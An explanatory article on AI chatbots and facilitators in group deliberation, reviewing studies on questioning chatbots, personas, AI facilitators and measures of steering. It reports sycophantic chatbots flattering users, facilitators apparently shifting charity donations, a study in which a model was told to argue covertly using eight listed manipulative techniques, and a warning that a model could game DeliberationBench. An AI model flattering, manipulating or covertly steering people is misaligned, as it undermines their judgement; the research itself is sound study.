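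Li and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say it doesn't describe off-the-shelf chatbots. Everyone in a group had the same preparation, so nobody knows whether discussions would improve if only a few residents used the AI.

### CivicChats and its checklists

CivicChats, a chatbot for American voters from the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, lets people choose how hard the AI pushes. They pick a ballot measure, which is a proposal that voters decide directly, and discuss it in one of three modes. The developers' post, *CivicChats*, describes them:

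- *Q&A* explains what the measure does and the main considerations on each side.
- *Argumentative* presents strong arguments against the user's position.
- *Reflective* asks which values lie behind the user's reaction, what their position depends on and what would change their mind.

The modes correspond roughly to informing, criticising and questioning. Users can record a position and update it as they go.

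The developers also built CivicEval to check how the chatbot behaves. It uses a separate language model to score whole conversations against checklists, along with simpler measures such as reply length. In Q&A mode the chatbot should not favour a side, but in the other two modes it should push back openly, without manipulative or leading language. Different standards make sense because a chatbot meant to argue with participants should not have to give both sides equal space.

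A checklist can catch a leading question in one conversation, but it is less suited to catching a pattern across conversations, such as the AI asking supporters of a measure tougher questions than it asks opponents. Catching that pattern would again require a symmetry test.

The developers acknowledge that good behaviour by a chatbot doesn't guarantee that voters reason better. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes an ongoing preregistered study that compares the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. The study covers voters' understanding, their confidence and how well they justify their positions, and the developers plan to follow up after a month. A search in October 2026 found no results from the study.

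*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 83 people prepared with a chatbot that always opposed them, always backed them or stayed balanced, then discussed the same topic with another person. Those who faced the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. Song and colleagues interpret the larger shifts as openness to revising a view. The shifts could equally show that the chatbot was persuasive, since it argued against people whether or not they were right.

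### Speaking for people who are absent

Private questioning can only draw out what a participant knows or can imagine. If the twelfth resident had stayed at home, the other eleven might never have thought of wheelchair access, however good the questions. Groups whose members all take the same side have a similar problem. In the AI Reflector experiment, people in one-sided groups became 0.32 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 3 during the discussion, while people in mixed groups hardly changed.

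Some researchers therefore use AI *personas*, simulated characters that present the views of people missing from the discussion. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the conversation live and generated comments from the perspectives of absent groups with a stake in the decision. Participants said the comments raised points they hadn't considered, but some were too general, and participants worried about relying on AI to understand other people's perspectives.

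Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, drew their personas from real opinions. They used a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people on climate policy and worked as follows:

1. Software sorted the survey responses into clusters, and a language model wrote a profile for each cluster, with its attitudes, motives and main arguments.
2. During a discussion, the AI compared the conversation with the profiles and chose the one most likely to be missing.
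3. It looked for points that this person would dispute and searched a set of documents for evidence.
4. It showed the group a card describing the persona and then posted the objections.

Sixteen students in four groups discussed two policies, compulsory energy improvements to homes and more offshore wind power. Each group had one 15-minute session with the persona AI and another with an AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Every two and a half minutes, the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted a message.

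Most groups with the persona AI moved away from their initial leaning, while two of the four groups with the common-ground AI moved further towards theirs. The shift towards the initial leaning was most noticeable in a group where three of the four members had started out opposed. Students rated the persona AI higher for bringing in new arguments and the common-ground AI higher for finding common ground. They saw no clear difference in respect or empathy.

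Xia and colleagues rightly call these results descriptive, because there were only four groups, their starting opinions were uneven, and no group met without AI. The result for the common-ground AI still suggests that summarising a lopsided discussion is risky, because the common ground is mostly the majority's view.

The study also treats movement away from a group's starting position as an improvement, which it may not be. An AI that always argues for the missing side will tend to pull a group back towards the middle, even when the group was right. If eleven residents favour a crossing outside the school because a child has been hurt there, a persona who objects to the delay for drivers may balance the discussion but do little to improve it.

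Whoever builds the personas also decides who counts as missing. Clustering can drop a rare concern from the personas, as it can from a summary or an opinion map. Residents can ask the real twelfth resident whether a weekend closure would work for her neighbour, but a persona would guess at the answer on behalf of people who never agreed to let it speak for them.

### An AI that agrees with everyone

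A questioning AI can also fail to challenge anyone because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. As *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out, a chatbot will probably encourage you whether you suggest that films are getting longer or shorter. On the street closure, it might tell the supporter that her point about safety is excellent and say the same to her opponent about deliveries.

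*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 people, in which agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and people more overconfident.

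*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, found instead that sycophancy affected how people felt about the conversation but not whether they changed their minds. The two findings may be compatible. Nearly all the spoken conversations included sycophancy, so the researchers had few without it for comparison. Agreement could also make people surer of a view without changing it.

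A sycophantic AI could easily pass the symmetry test, but it still affects the group, since residents who have each been told they are right may listen less to one another. However, in Song and colleagues' experiment, people who had prepared with the agreeable chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner. A little encouragement might also help the twelfth resident raise a point nobody else shares.

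Simply telling an AI to disagree more does not solve sycophancy, because an AI that always objects, like one that always agrees, responds without regard to whether the user is right. The AI Reflector's instructions ruled out both empty praise and objections invented for the sake of a challenge. Developers also need to check for sycophancy and the model's own opinions together, since a model that flatters its users may still favour one side. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure both.

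User ratings will tend to favour sycophantic AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people chatted with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected if all were equally popular. People who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say that they had chosen for the most useful advice. If the council picks a chatbot by asking residents which one they enjoyed, it may well pick the one that questioned them least.

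## AI that facilitates a live discussion

An AI facilitator directly influences who speaks in a meeting, about what and for how long, whereas an AI that questions residents privately affects the meeting only through what they bring to it. The twelfth resident can point out before the vote that a written summary leaves out wheelchair access, but she has no text to correct if a facilitator never invites her to speak.

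### Steering with true sentences

Every facilitator, human or AI, has to decide when to speak, whom to invite to speak, what to restate and when to say the group has agreed. Each of these decisions could change the outcome on the street closure, even if everything the facilitator writes is true. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) lists the 53 rules that its AI facilitator follows, which show how software might make these decisions.

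- *When to speak.* One rule keeps the facilitator silent while messages arrive less than 20 seconds apart. This lets people talk freely, but it favours those who type fast. If the twelfth resident needs a minute to write about her neighbour's taxi, the others may have moved on to parking before she finishes.
- *Whom to invite.* Another rule tells the facilitator to ask a quiet member to react to a specific point that an active member has made. "Do you agree that lorries could come before ten?" brings the twelfth resident into the discussion, but only to talk about lorries.
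- *What to restate.* Suppose the residents have floated four ideas, and the facilitator writes, "Two of you have mentioned closing at weekends." That is true, but weekend closure is now the proposal that everyone else has to argue against.
- *When to call agreement.* Suppose eight residents would accept weekend closure at 8.40, and three of them change their minds at 8.45 after hearing about the taxi. A facilitator who closes the discussion at 8.42 reports eight in favour. One who waits reports five, and both reports are accurate.

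The published rules for deciding when a group has agreed can conflict. Under one rule, the facilitator should not look for hidden disagreement when a group converges quickly, willingly and enthusiastically. Under another, it should test early agreement that nobody has given reasons for. Either rule could apply to seven keen supporters of closure, and the twelfth resident may get a chance to speak only if the facilitator follows the second.

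### Nine charities and five minutes

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested AI facilitators on decisions about real money. Participants worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three charities from a list of nine, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The researchers donated $7,200 in total and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

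They ran two experiments with 879 participants in all, a few of whom took part twice:

- The *model comparison* (204 people, 68 groups) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini the same brief instruction to help the group agree on a split.
- The *strategy comparison* (675 people, 225 groups) tested two Gemini facilitators against no facilitator. A "summarisation" facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out overlaps and contrasts. A "principles" facilitator watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with a short question.

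Every group tried all three versions in its experiment, in random order.

One published conversation from the model comparison shows how restating and closing can work together. The group was choosing a split between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member proposed 40/40/20, with the orphans getting 20%. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but was happy to change, and the third preferred the animal charities but gave no numbers. After the facilitator repeated both splits, the first member said that 50/50/0 would be fine too. The facilitator called this the member's "suggestion", asked whether everyone was comfortable with it, and invited anyone who wasn't to argue for a "symbolic" share for the orphans. All three accepted, and the facilitator announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after opening the discussion.

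The facilitator could just as well have proposed the midpoint, 45/45/10. But the members seemed pleased with the result and might have reached it on their own, so the conversation doesn't show that the facilitator changed the outcome.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the allocations match and about 0 when they are no more alike than chance. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100:

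score = (300α + 100) / 4

Chance-level agreement therefore scores 25. The table shows the average results of the strategy comparison for each round.

| | No facilitator | Summarisation | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement score during the discussion | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
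| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator clearly affected agreement. If we treat the conditions as independent, the effect of the summarisation facilitator could range from about 3 points less agreement to 9 points more. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but in these averages the principles groups gained less than the groups without a facilitator. Agreement also had little room to increase, since at least half of the unfacilitated rounds ended in complete agreement.

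### Whether the facilitators moved the money

Groups with a facilitator gave less to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, than groups without one. Its share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summarisation facilitator. The average charity received a third of the budget in its round, so the larger drop is about a sixth of a typical share.

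Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they designed the experiment to detect changes in agreement rather than in donations to particular charities. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, and about one of them would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for both shifts and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides 5% by 18, which lowers the threshold to 0.0028, and both shifts would still pass.

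Those p-values imply 95% intervals no wider than −8.8 to −2.2 points for the principles facilitator and −6.1 to −1.5 points for the summarisation facilitator.

However, these intervals may be too narrow, because three people who have just agreed on a split don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. Each group discussed the charity in only one of its rounds, so each condition has about 75 groups, or 225 people, and the researchers don't say whether their test counted groups or people. If it counted people, and the members of each group had finished with identical allocations, the correct intervals could be √3 times as wide. The interval for the principles facilitator would then run from −11.2 to +0.2, which includes zero.

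The two shifts also don't confirm each other as much as they seem to, because both are measured against the same comparison groups. If the groups without a facilitator happened to be unusually keen on the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share.

The researchers also report that Gemini raised an animal welfare charity's share in the model comparison, but this evidence is weaker because that experiment had no unfacilitated rounds for comparison.

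The amount of money was small. If every group had counted equally, the two shifts would have cost the Global Fund for Women roughly $65 of the $6,281 paid out in the strategy comparison. The fund still received $712, slightly more than an equal one-ninth share.

#### Bias or better consideration

Parisi and colleagues think that facilitators turned unusual proposals into reference points by repeating them, as in the conversation about the orphans. Repetition could explain why allocations moved, but not why so many groups moved in the same direction. It also doesn't fit the relative sizes of the two shifts, since restating was mainly the job of the summarisation facilitator, which had the smaller effect.

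Perhaps the facilitator's questions made people think harder. The Global Fund for Women said that it invests in women-led organisations, while some of the other charities promised food, medicine or eye surgery. In one conversation without a facilitator, a member found the women's charity too vague about how it would spend the money. A facilitator that keeps asking for reasons may bring out more doubts like this. If so, the facilitator still steered the groups, but by getting them to consider something relevant.

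Researchers could settle part of this question with the experiment's existing data. The published comparison uses allocations made after the discussion, but participants also recorded an allocation beforehand, so researchers could check whether the groups already differed before the facilitator wrote anything. They could also count which proposals the facilitators repeated. If members suggested high and low shares for the charity equally often and the facilitators mostly repeated the low ones, that would be evidence of bias.

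To test whether the facilitated groups considered their decisions better, researchers need some standard for a well-considered decision. They could, for example, ask other people to spend an hour studying the charities' accounts before dividing the money. If the facilitated groups came closer to those allocations than the unfacilitated groups did, the shift would look like an improvement. In a new experiment, researchers could also swap the names of two charities but keep their descriptions, to see whether the model treats the names differently.

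### The illusion of inclusion

Participants in the strategy comparison preferred having a facilitator, and this preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When explaining why they liked a facilitator, they mentioned inclusivity 90 times for the summarisation version and 106 times for the principles version. Yet members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator than without one. Parisi and colleagues call this mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

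There is only limited evidence that people felt more included with a facilitator. When the researchers asked everyone whether they had felt heard and understood, the average rating was slightly higher without one. The claim of greater inclusion comes from comments by people who had already said they preferred a facilitator, and even they praised the recaps (141 comments) and the useful questions (134) more often than inclusion. According to the paper's abstract, participants also trusted the process more when facilitators influenced the outcome, but none of the survey questions listed in the paper asks about trust.

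Message counts also measure only how much each person talked, not whose ideas the group took up. Even without a facilitator, the groups shared the conversation quite evenly. The variance in their message counts was 2.2, whereas it would average at least 15 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 3.3 if a randomly chosen member had written each of the 15 messages. It is hard to stay unnoticed in a group of three but much easier among twelve residents, so a facilitator might make more difference in the larger group.

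Even so, the facilitators' results don't easily explain the preference for them. In the model comparison, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote about five times as many words as the three members combined, while Claude Haiku wrote about twice as many. Participants liked Haiku least, giving it 3.1 out of 5 for making the discussion more productive, compared with 4.1 for Gemini and 4.2 for GPT-5 mini. But agreement rose by 27.9 points in the Haiku groups, 26.2 in the Gemini groups and 17.3 in the GPT-5 mini groups. Participants may have rated facilitators more highly for visible effort.

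Some people preferred no facilitator. They commented 239 times that the group had agreed well without one, and some found that the AI interrupted their thinking.

### Thirty facts about three cities

The charity task has no correct answer, so it can't show whether a facilitator leads groups to better decisions. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that has one, called a *hidden profile*. Each member of a group knows different facts, and the facts that any one member knows point to the wrong option. The group can find the right option only by combining what its members know.

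In this Microsoft Research experiment, groups of five spent ten minutes choosing a fictional city to host a sporting event. There were ten facts about each city. A good fact, such as friendly residents, counted as +1, a bad one as −1 and an irrelevant one as 0.

| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Score on one member's facts | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

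Everyone therefore started with a reason to prefer Myloria, although Eldoron was the best choice. The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups (1,475 people) to one of four conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew, and some had a sixth participant as an untrained facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, now an old model, as facilitator, and it wrote to the group every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither kind of facilitator was given any of the facts.

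Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. The researchers had preregistered these comparisons, and the results hold after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the gain may have come from people who would otherwise have shared nothing new. The AI addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, with prompts such as "Red, we haven't heard from you", compared with 25% for human facilitators.

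| | No facilitator | One message | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member shared a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts shared favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The extra information didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups in each condition, the true effect of the AI could be from about 23 points worse to 6 points better than no facilitator. The experiment therefore makes a large improvement unlikely, but it doesn't show that the AI made decisions worse.

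The table suggests two reasons. Sharing three more of the 30 facts hardly changed which city the shared evidence favoured (63% compared with 60%), and most groups whose evidence favoured Eldoron still didn't choose it. An extra point for Myloria roughly halved the odds that a group would choose Eldoron over it, while an extra point for Eldoron raised those odds by only about half. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people kept favouring the city they had liked at the start. The researchers had kept the AI from recommending a city or weighing the facts so that the decision would remain the group's own.

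The wheelchair point resembles a hidden fact, because only one resident knows about her neighbour's taxi. An AI facilitator might well get her to mention it. But if the others arrived in favour of closure, they could hear the point, agree that it matters and still vote for closure.

On five-point scales, participants rated the AI above the human facilitators for drawing out information (by 0.41 points) and for summarising it (by 0.59), and the AI did draw out more. They also found it more distracting (by 0.38), and one person felt singled out. But people in all four conditions thought their discussions had been about equally productive, even though most groups had chosen the wrong city.

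### A facilitator with a rulebook

The 53 rules that Liu and colleagues publish come from a system called GUIDE. No person wrote them. A language model learned them from real conversations as follows:

1. The researchers recorded 144 groups of three, 432 people in all, as they discussed a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity. AI facilitators helped them, following instructions that the researchers had written for each task.
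2. The model read batches of transcripts, together with the participants' feedback, and drew lessons from them.
3. It turned the lessons into rules by adding, editing, merging or deleting entries in a rulebook that started out empty.
4. At sampled points in other conversations, a second model, the judge, compared what the facilitator would do under the new rules and the old ones.
5. The system credited or blamed each rule that the facilitator had cited, and removed rules that did harm or that it never used. It then returned to step 2, for 30 rounds in total.

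The judge strongly influenced what the system learned. An early version agreed poorly with human raters (a kappa of 0.29), and the system learned from it to speak up after a fixed number of messages, a rule no rater had endorsed. The researchers revised the judge until kappa reached 0.70 on 50 test cases. Human raters agreed with one another only 47% of the time, so the judge represents a majority opinion about good facilitation rather than a settled standard.

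The researchers then tried the learned rules on 154 new groups (462 people). The facilitator wrote 29% fewer words than earlier facilitators, and participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60). The average rating for how psychologically safe people felt, the main measure, rose from 4.62 to 4.67, which could be due to chance.

The quieter facilitator may also have missed mistakes. Negotiators had to divide a pot of money exactly, and the number of agreements that left some of it unallocated rose from 3 in 130 to 12 in 138. This increase could also be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. But the facilitator rarely acted on its rule to check agreements for such errors.

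The comparison has two larger weaknesses. The researchers ran the two studies one after the other instead of assigning people at random, and participants in the second study were more sceptical of AI facilitators from the start. Every group also had a facilitator, so the results can't show whether the learned rules are better than no facilitation. In the policy discussions, participants in both studies moved 0.15 points towards the proposal on a five-point scale, but we can't tell from the results whether the facilitators contributed to this shift.

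The main advantage for an organiser is being able to read the rules. One of them forbids example numbers, because these can anchor a group's decision. In the charity experiments, GPT-5 mini opened one conversation with three ready-made splits, including one labelled "urgent need", and a member picked it. An organiser who reads the rules before a meeting can object to any that might disadvantage someone, such as a slow typist.

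The software also records which rules the facilitator cites for each decision to speak or stay silent. However, these citations are the model's own explanation, and the cited rule may not have caused the decision. A better check would be to delete the rule, rerun the same conversation and see whether the facilitator behaves differently.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Participants rated the learned facilitator 0.30 points lower than the earlier ones for making discussions productive, even though they reported less friction. Part of this gap existed beforehand, because people in the second study had expected less. The facilitator's silence also seems to have lowered its ratings. Among people who had been willing to use an AI facilitator, those who ended up dissatisfied had seen it speak 3.5 times per conversation, compared with 4.1 times for those who were satisfied. Liu and colleagues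 didn't randomly vary how often it spoke, so the dissatisfied participants' conversations may have needed more help.

If the residents rated several facilitators, they would probably favour a talkative one, much as people favour a sycophantic chatbot. Some of the talk might be useful, since hidden-profile groups were more likely to hear a new fact from every member when the AI named those who had been silent. But the residents' ratings would be weak evidence of whether they had made a better decision about the street, and even weaker evidence of whether the facilitator had shifted the vote, because each resident takes part in only one version of the meeting. To measure that shift, researchers would have to compare groups with and without the facilitator, using enough groups to detect a difference of a few points.

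*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment that measures both what participants learn and how good they think the process was. In spring 2026, about 400 university students deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers randomly varied whether AI helped students learn about the topic and, separately, whether it helped them combine their viewpoints. Surveys before and after the discussion measured knowledge and attitudes, and the final survey also covered students' views of the discussion's quality and outcome. The researchers could therefore check whether students who thought the discussion was better had also learned more. The experiment tests AI's role in two stages of deliberation, not in live facilitation specifically, and the published abstract reports no findings.

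## Measuring whether a group was helped or steered

A change in the residents' opinions after an AI joins the discussion doesn't by itself show whether the AI helped or steered them. If a summary wins over three opponents of the street closure, their votes will be the same whether it answered their worries about deliveries or left out wheelchair access. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure something besides the votes, or vary what the AI does and see how the votes change.

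### What the usual measures miss

Asking participants whether the AI helped is easy but unreliable. In their policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro secretly argue for one side. People rated it 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness when its instructions told it to use manipulative techniques, and 4.25 when they didn't. They rated it 3.50 and 3.70, respectively, for being balanced and objective. People seem to have noticed a slight difference, but they rated both versions above the midpoint for balance even though both were arguing for one side.

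Agreement rises when a group finds a good compromise, but also when it settles on vague wording or never hears the best reason to disagree. A summary that restored the access point would probably make the residents agree less, even though they would understand the plan better.

The Discourse Quality Index scores only what people say, so it doesn't detect omissions. The residents will score well if they justify every claim about deliveries, treat one another with respect and look for a compromise, even if access never comes up. People also score higher for giving reasons, whether or not the reasons are true. *Beyond Polarization*, which uses a similar scale, counts examples and anecdotes as justification, so a false story would raise a speaker's score.

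A quiz can show whether people learned something, but residents who learn mainly about one side can score higher and still have a more lopsided understanding. Scoring the facts for and against closure separately would show this. It wouldn't show the missing point about access unless the quiz asked about access, so someone who hasn't seen the AI's output should write the questions.

The direction of a shift shows which side gained but not why. If the traffic counts support closure, an honest summary will also move votes towards it. An average shift of zero doesn't rule out manipulation either, because the AI could have pushed half the residents towards closure and half away from it.

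Later endorsement, finally, covers only the influence that people know about. Residents who never learn of the omission will have nothing to object to.

### Deliberative Polls as a standard

Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing an AI's influence with influence that many people already consider legitimate. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, uses Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a blog post, the same three researchers (Dale et al.) state the premise that an AI should affect a person's views much as taking part in a Deliberative Poll on the same topic would have. People who disagree about taxes can still accept this standard, because it concerns how opinions change rather than which opinion is correct.

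The benchmark contains 65 proposals from four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in all. Twenty-nine concern national policy, such as a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and nuclear power, and the other 36 concern how chatbots should behave.

Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with an AI and rated the proposals again. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of twelve topics and one of six models, all now old: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

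Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the AI chats too. This held for national policy (*p* = 0.02), for chatbots (*p* = 0.01), and within groups defined by political party. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to explain it on its own. But the travel group was a third the size of the discussion group, so a weak pattern would have been harder to detect.

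The polls and the chats differed in what happened to disagreement:

- The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 points in the polls. It rose by 0.11 points after chats about national policy and by 0.10 after chats about chatbots. The rise was not clearly different from the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).
- The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls. After the AI chats it was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be chance.

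Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may tell both a Democrat and a Republican what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that people soften their views when they meet someone who holds the opposite view, and even a chatbot that isn't sycophantic can't provide such a meeting.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated them quite differently. GPT-5, for example, scored lower than the others on most ratings. This is further evidence that people's ratings of an AI are a poor guide to its influence. But only about 43 people discussed each of the twelve topics with each model, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences between models.

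#### What a match can hide

A correlation across many proposals can be high even if the AI steers people on one of them. Suppose a poll raised support for five proposals by one point each and lowered it for five others by one point. Suppose an AI had the same effect on nine of the ten but moved people the opposite way on the tenth, the street closure. The correlation between the two sets of changes would still be 0.82. A general tilt, such as the AI also raising support for every proposal by half a point, wouldn't change the correlation at all.

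An AI could also match the poll's result by misleading people. Suppose a Deliberative Poll about the street moved people towards closure because they discussed wheelchair access and agreed on an exemption. A summary that hid the access problem would move people in the same direction, and the benchmark would count that as a match. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty arguments or a one-sided account. They recommend also testing whether people end up with true beliefs and whether the AI represents different viewpoints fairly.

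For similar reasons, the researchers warn developers not to train models to score well on DeliberationBench. A developer could teach a model which way opinion moved in each poll and have it push users that way by whatever means worked, and the model would score well because it steered people. Dale and colleagues treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern, but they don't consider a correlation of one ideal. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently, and an AI with better information than the poll's briefing could be right to move people the other way.

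The standard has its own limits. Experts decide what goes into a poll's briefing, and nobody can do that from a neutral position. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant information had changed within a few years.

#### From private chats to a room

DeliberationBench tests private conversations, so its results may not apply to a group that shares one AI output. Random errors would cancel out across thousands of private chats, but an error in a shared summary pushes everyone in the group the same way.

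Discussion can also weaken or strengthen an AI's influence. The AI Reflector's early effect on how much opinions changed was no longer clear after the groups had talked. But residents could amplify a shared summary's effect by repeating its points to one another.

A closer test would be to run a Deliberative Poll with the AI in only some rooms, chosen at random. Everyone would get the same briefing and experts, so a difference between the two sets of rooms could be attributed to the AI. The test still wouldn't show whether the difference was an improvement.

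### Convergence without a discussion

Opinion narrowed in the polls but not in the AI chats. *Beyond Polarization* gives reasons to doubt that a narrower spread is much of a sign of success. It examines three online deliberations, two of which had control groups that answered the same surveys twice but were not briefed and did not join a discussion. The 2022 event covered safety in virtual worlds, with 71 survey questions. The 2023 event, which also supplied the chatbot proposals for DeliberationBench, had 44 questions about generative AI.

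| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, surveys only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Typical (median) change in the variance of opinion | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which the variance grew | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

People who only answered surveys converged on nearly every question. Answering a question once may prompt people to think about it, and some extreme first answers may just be careless. In 2022 the survey-only group typically converged more than those who had deliberated. Anyone who judged the event by how far it reduced disagreement would have concluded that repeating the survey worked better than deliberating.

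This also affects how we read DeliberationBench. Variance among the 2023 controls fell by 5.8%. If the spread of opinion started at about 3 points, which is a guess, that would reduce it by about 0.09 points, which is much of the 0.13-point fall in the original polls. Part of the contrast between the polls and the AI chats may therefore come from repeated surveys rather than deliberation.

#### Who agrees with whom

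*Beyond Polarization* proposes a further measure, *opinion mixing*, which records whether people change places relative to one another. It uses a statistic called Kendall's τ. For every pair of people, we check whether the one who was more in favour before the discussion is still more in favour afterwards. Then

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

Suppose four residents rate the closure 1, 3, 7 and 9 out of 10. After the discussion, their ratings are 3, 4, 6 and 7. Everyone has moved towards the middle, all six pairs keep their order, and τ is 1. Suppose instead that their ratings end up as 6, 3, 7 and 4. These are the same four numbers, so the average and the spread are the same as in the first outcome. But the strongest opponent now mildly favours the closure, and the strongest supporter mildly opposes it. Three of the six pairs have swapped, and τ is 0.

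The deliberators mixed more than the controls on nearly every question (69 of 71 in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023), but the difference was small. The median τ was 0.248 for deliberators and 0.296 for controls in 2022, and 0.327 and 0.385 in 2023. This means that about 62% of pairs kept their order among the 2022 deliberators and 65% among the controls, compared with 66% and 69% in 2023.

The paper plausibly suggests that mixing reflects genuine reconsideration, since conformity alone would pull everyone towards the average without changing their order. But more than 30% of pairs swapped order even among people who had discussed nothing, so much of the mixing must come from unstable answers or private second thoughts. An AI would also increase mixing if it confused people, or if it pushed residents in different directions, whatever reasons it gave them. Mixing can therefore help show that a group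 did more than drift together, but not that it had good reasons.

### Counting techniques and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* occurs when an AI tries to bypass someone's judgement, whether or not it succeeds. *Outcome harm* occurs when the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their disadvantage. An AI could therefore do process harm to the residents without changing any votes.

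As a stand-in for process harm, the researchers counted how many of the AI's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- casting other people as outsiders or speaking ill of them
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers asked people to rate a policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then offered them a chance to act. In the policy studies, for example, people could sign a petition or donate part of their payment. The organisations were fictional, and the researchers told people this afterwards.

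The table shows what percentage of people who began on the opposite side from the AI, or from the information cards in the control group, switched sides. The percentages combine the paper's counts from Britain, the United States and India.

| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided information cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| AI without instructions to manipulate | 46% | 62% | 41% |
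| AI with instructions to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative technique when its instructions called for one, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Health was the only topic where the instructions clearly increased the number of people who changed sides.

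Changes in belief didn't always come with changes in action either. Both versions of the AI led more people to sign the policy petition than the cards did (39% and 40%, compared with 34%), but neither clearly increased donations. Some residents who tell a survey that they now support the closure may still vote against it.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations. The AI may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting it.

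The AI's measured effect depends heavily on what it is compared with. It looks weak in the health column partly because the cards it was compared with, which resembled customer reviews, were unusually persuasive. Similarly, a council might find that an AI summary changes many votes compared with no summary, but hardly any compared with a summary by the town clerk.

Results also varied between countries, especially between India and the other two, so results from one population may not hold for another. The studies cover one model in private text chats, and Akbulut and colleagues say the studies only partly address the manipulation of groups. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that the research was meant to demonstrate general manipulation capabilities, not to test its models' safeguards.

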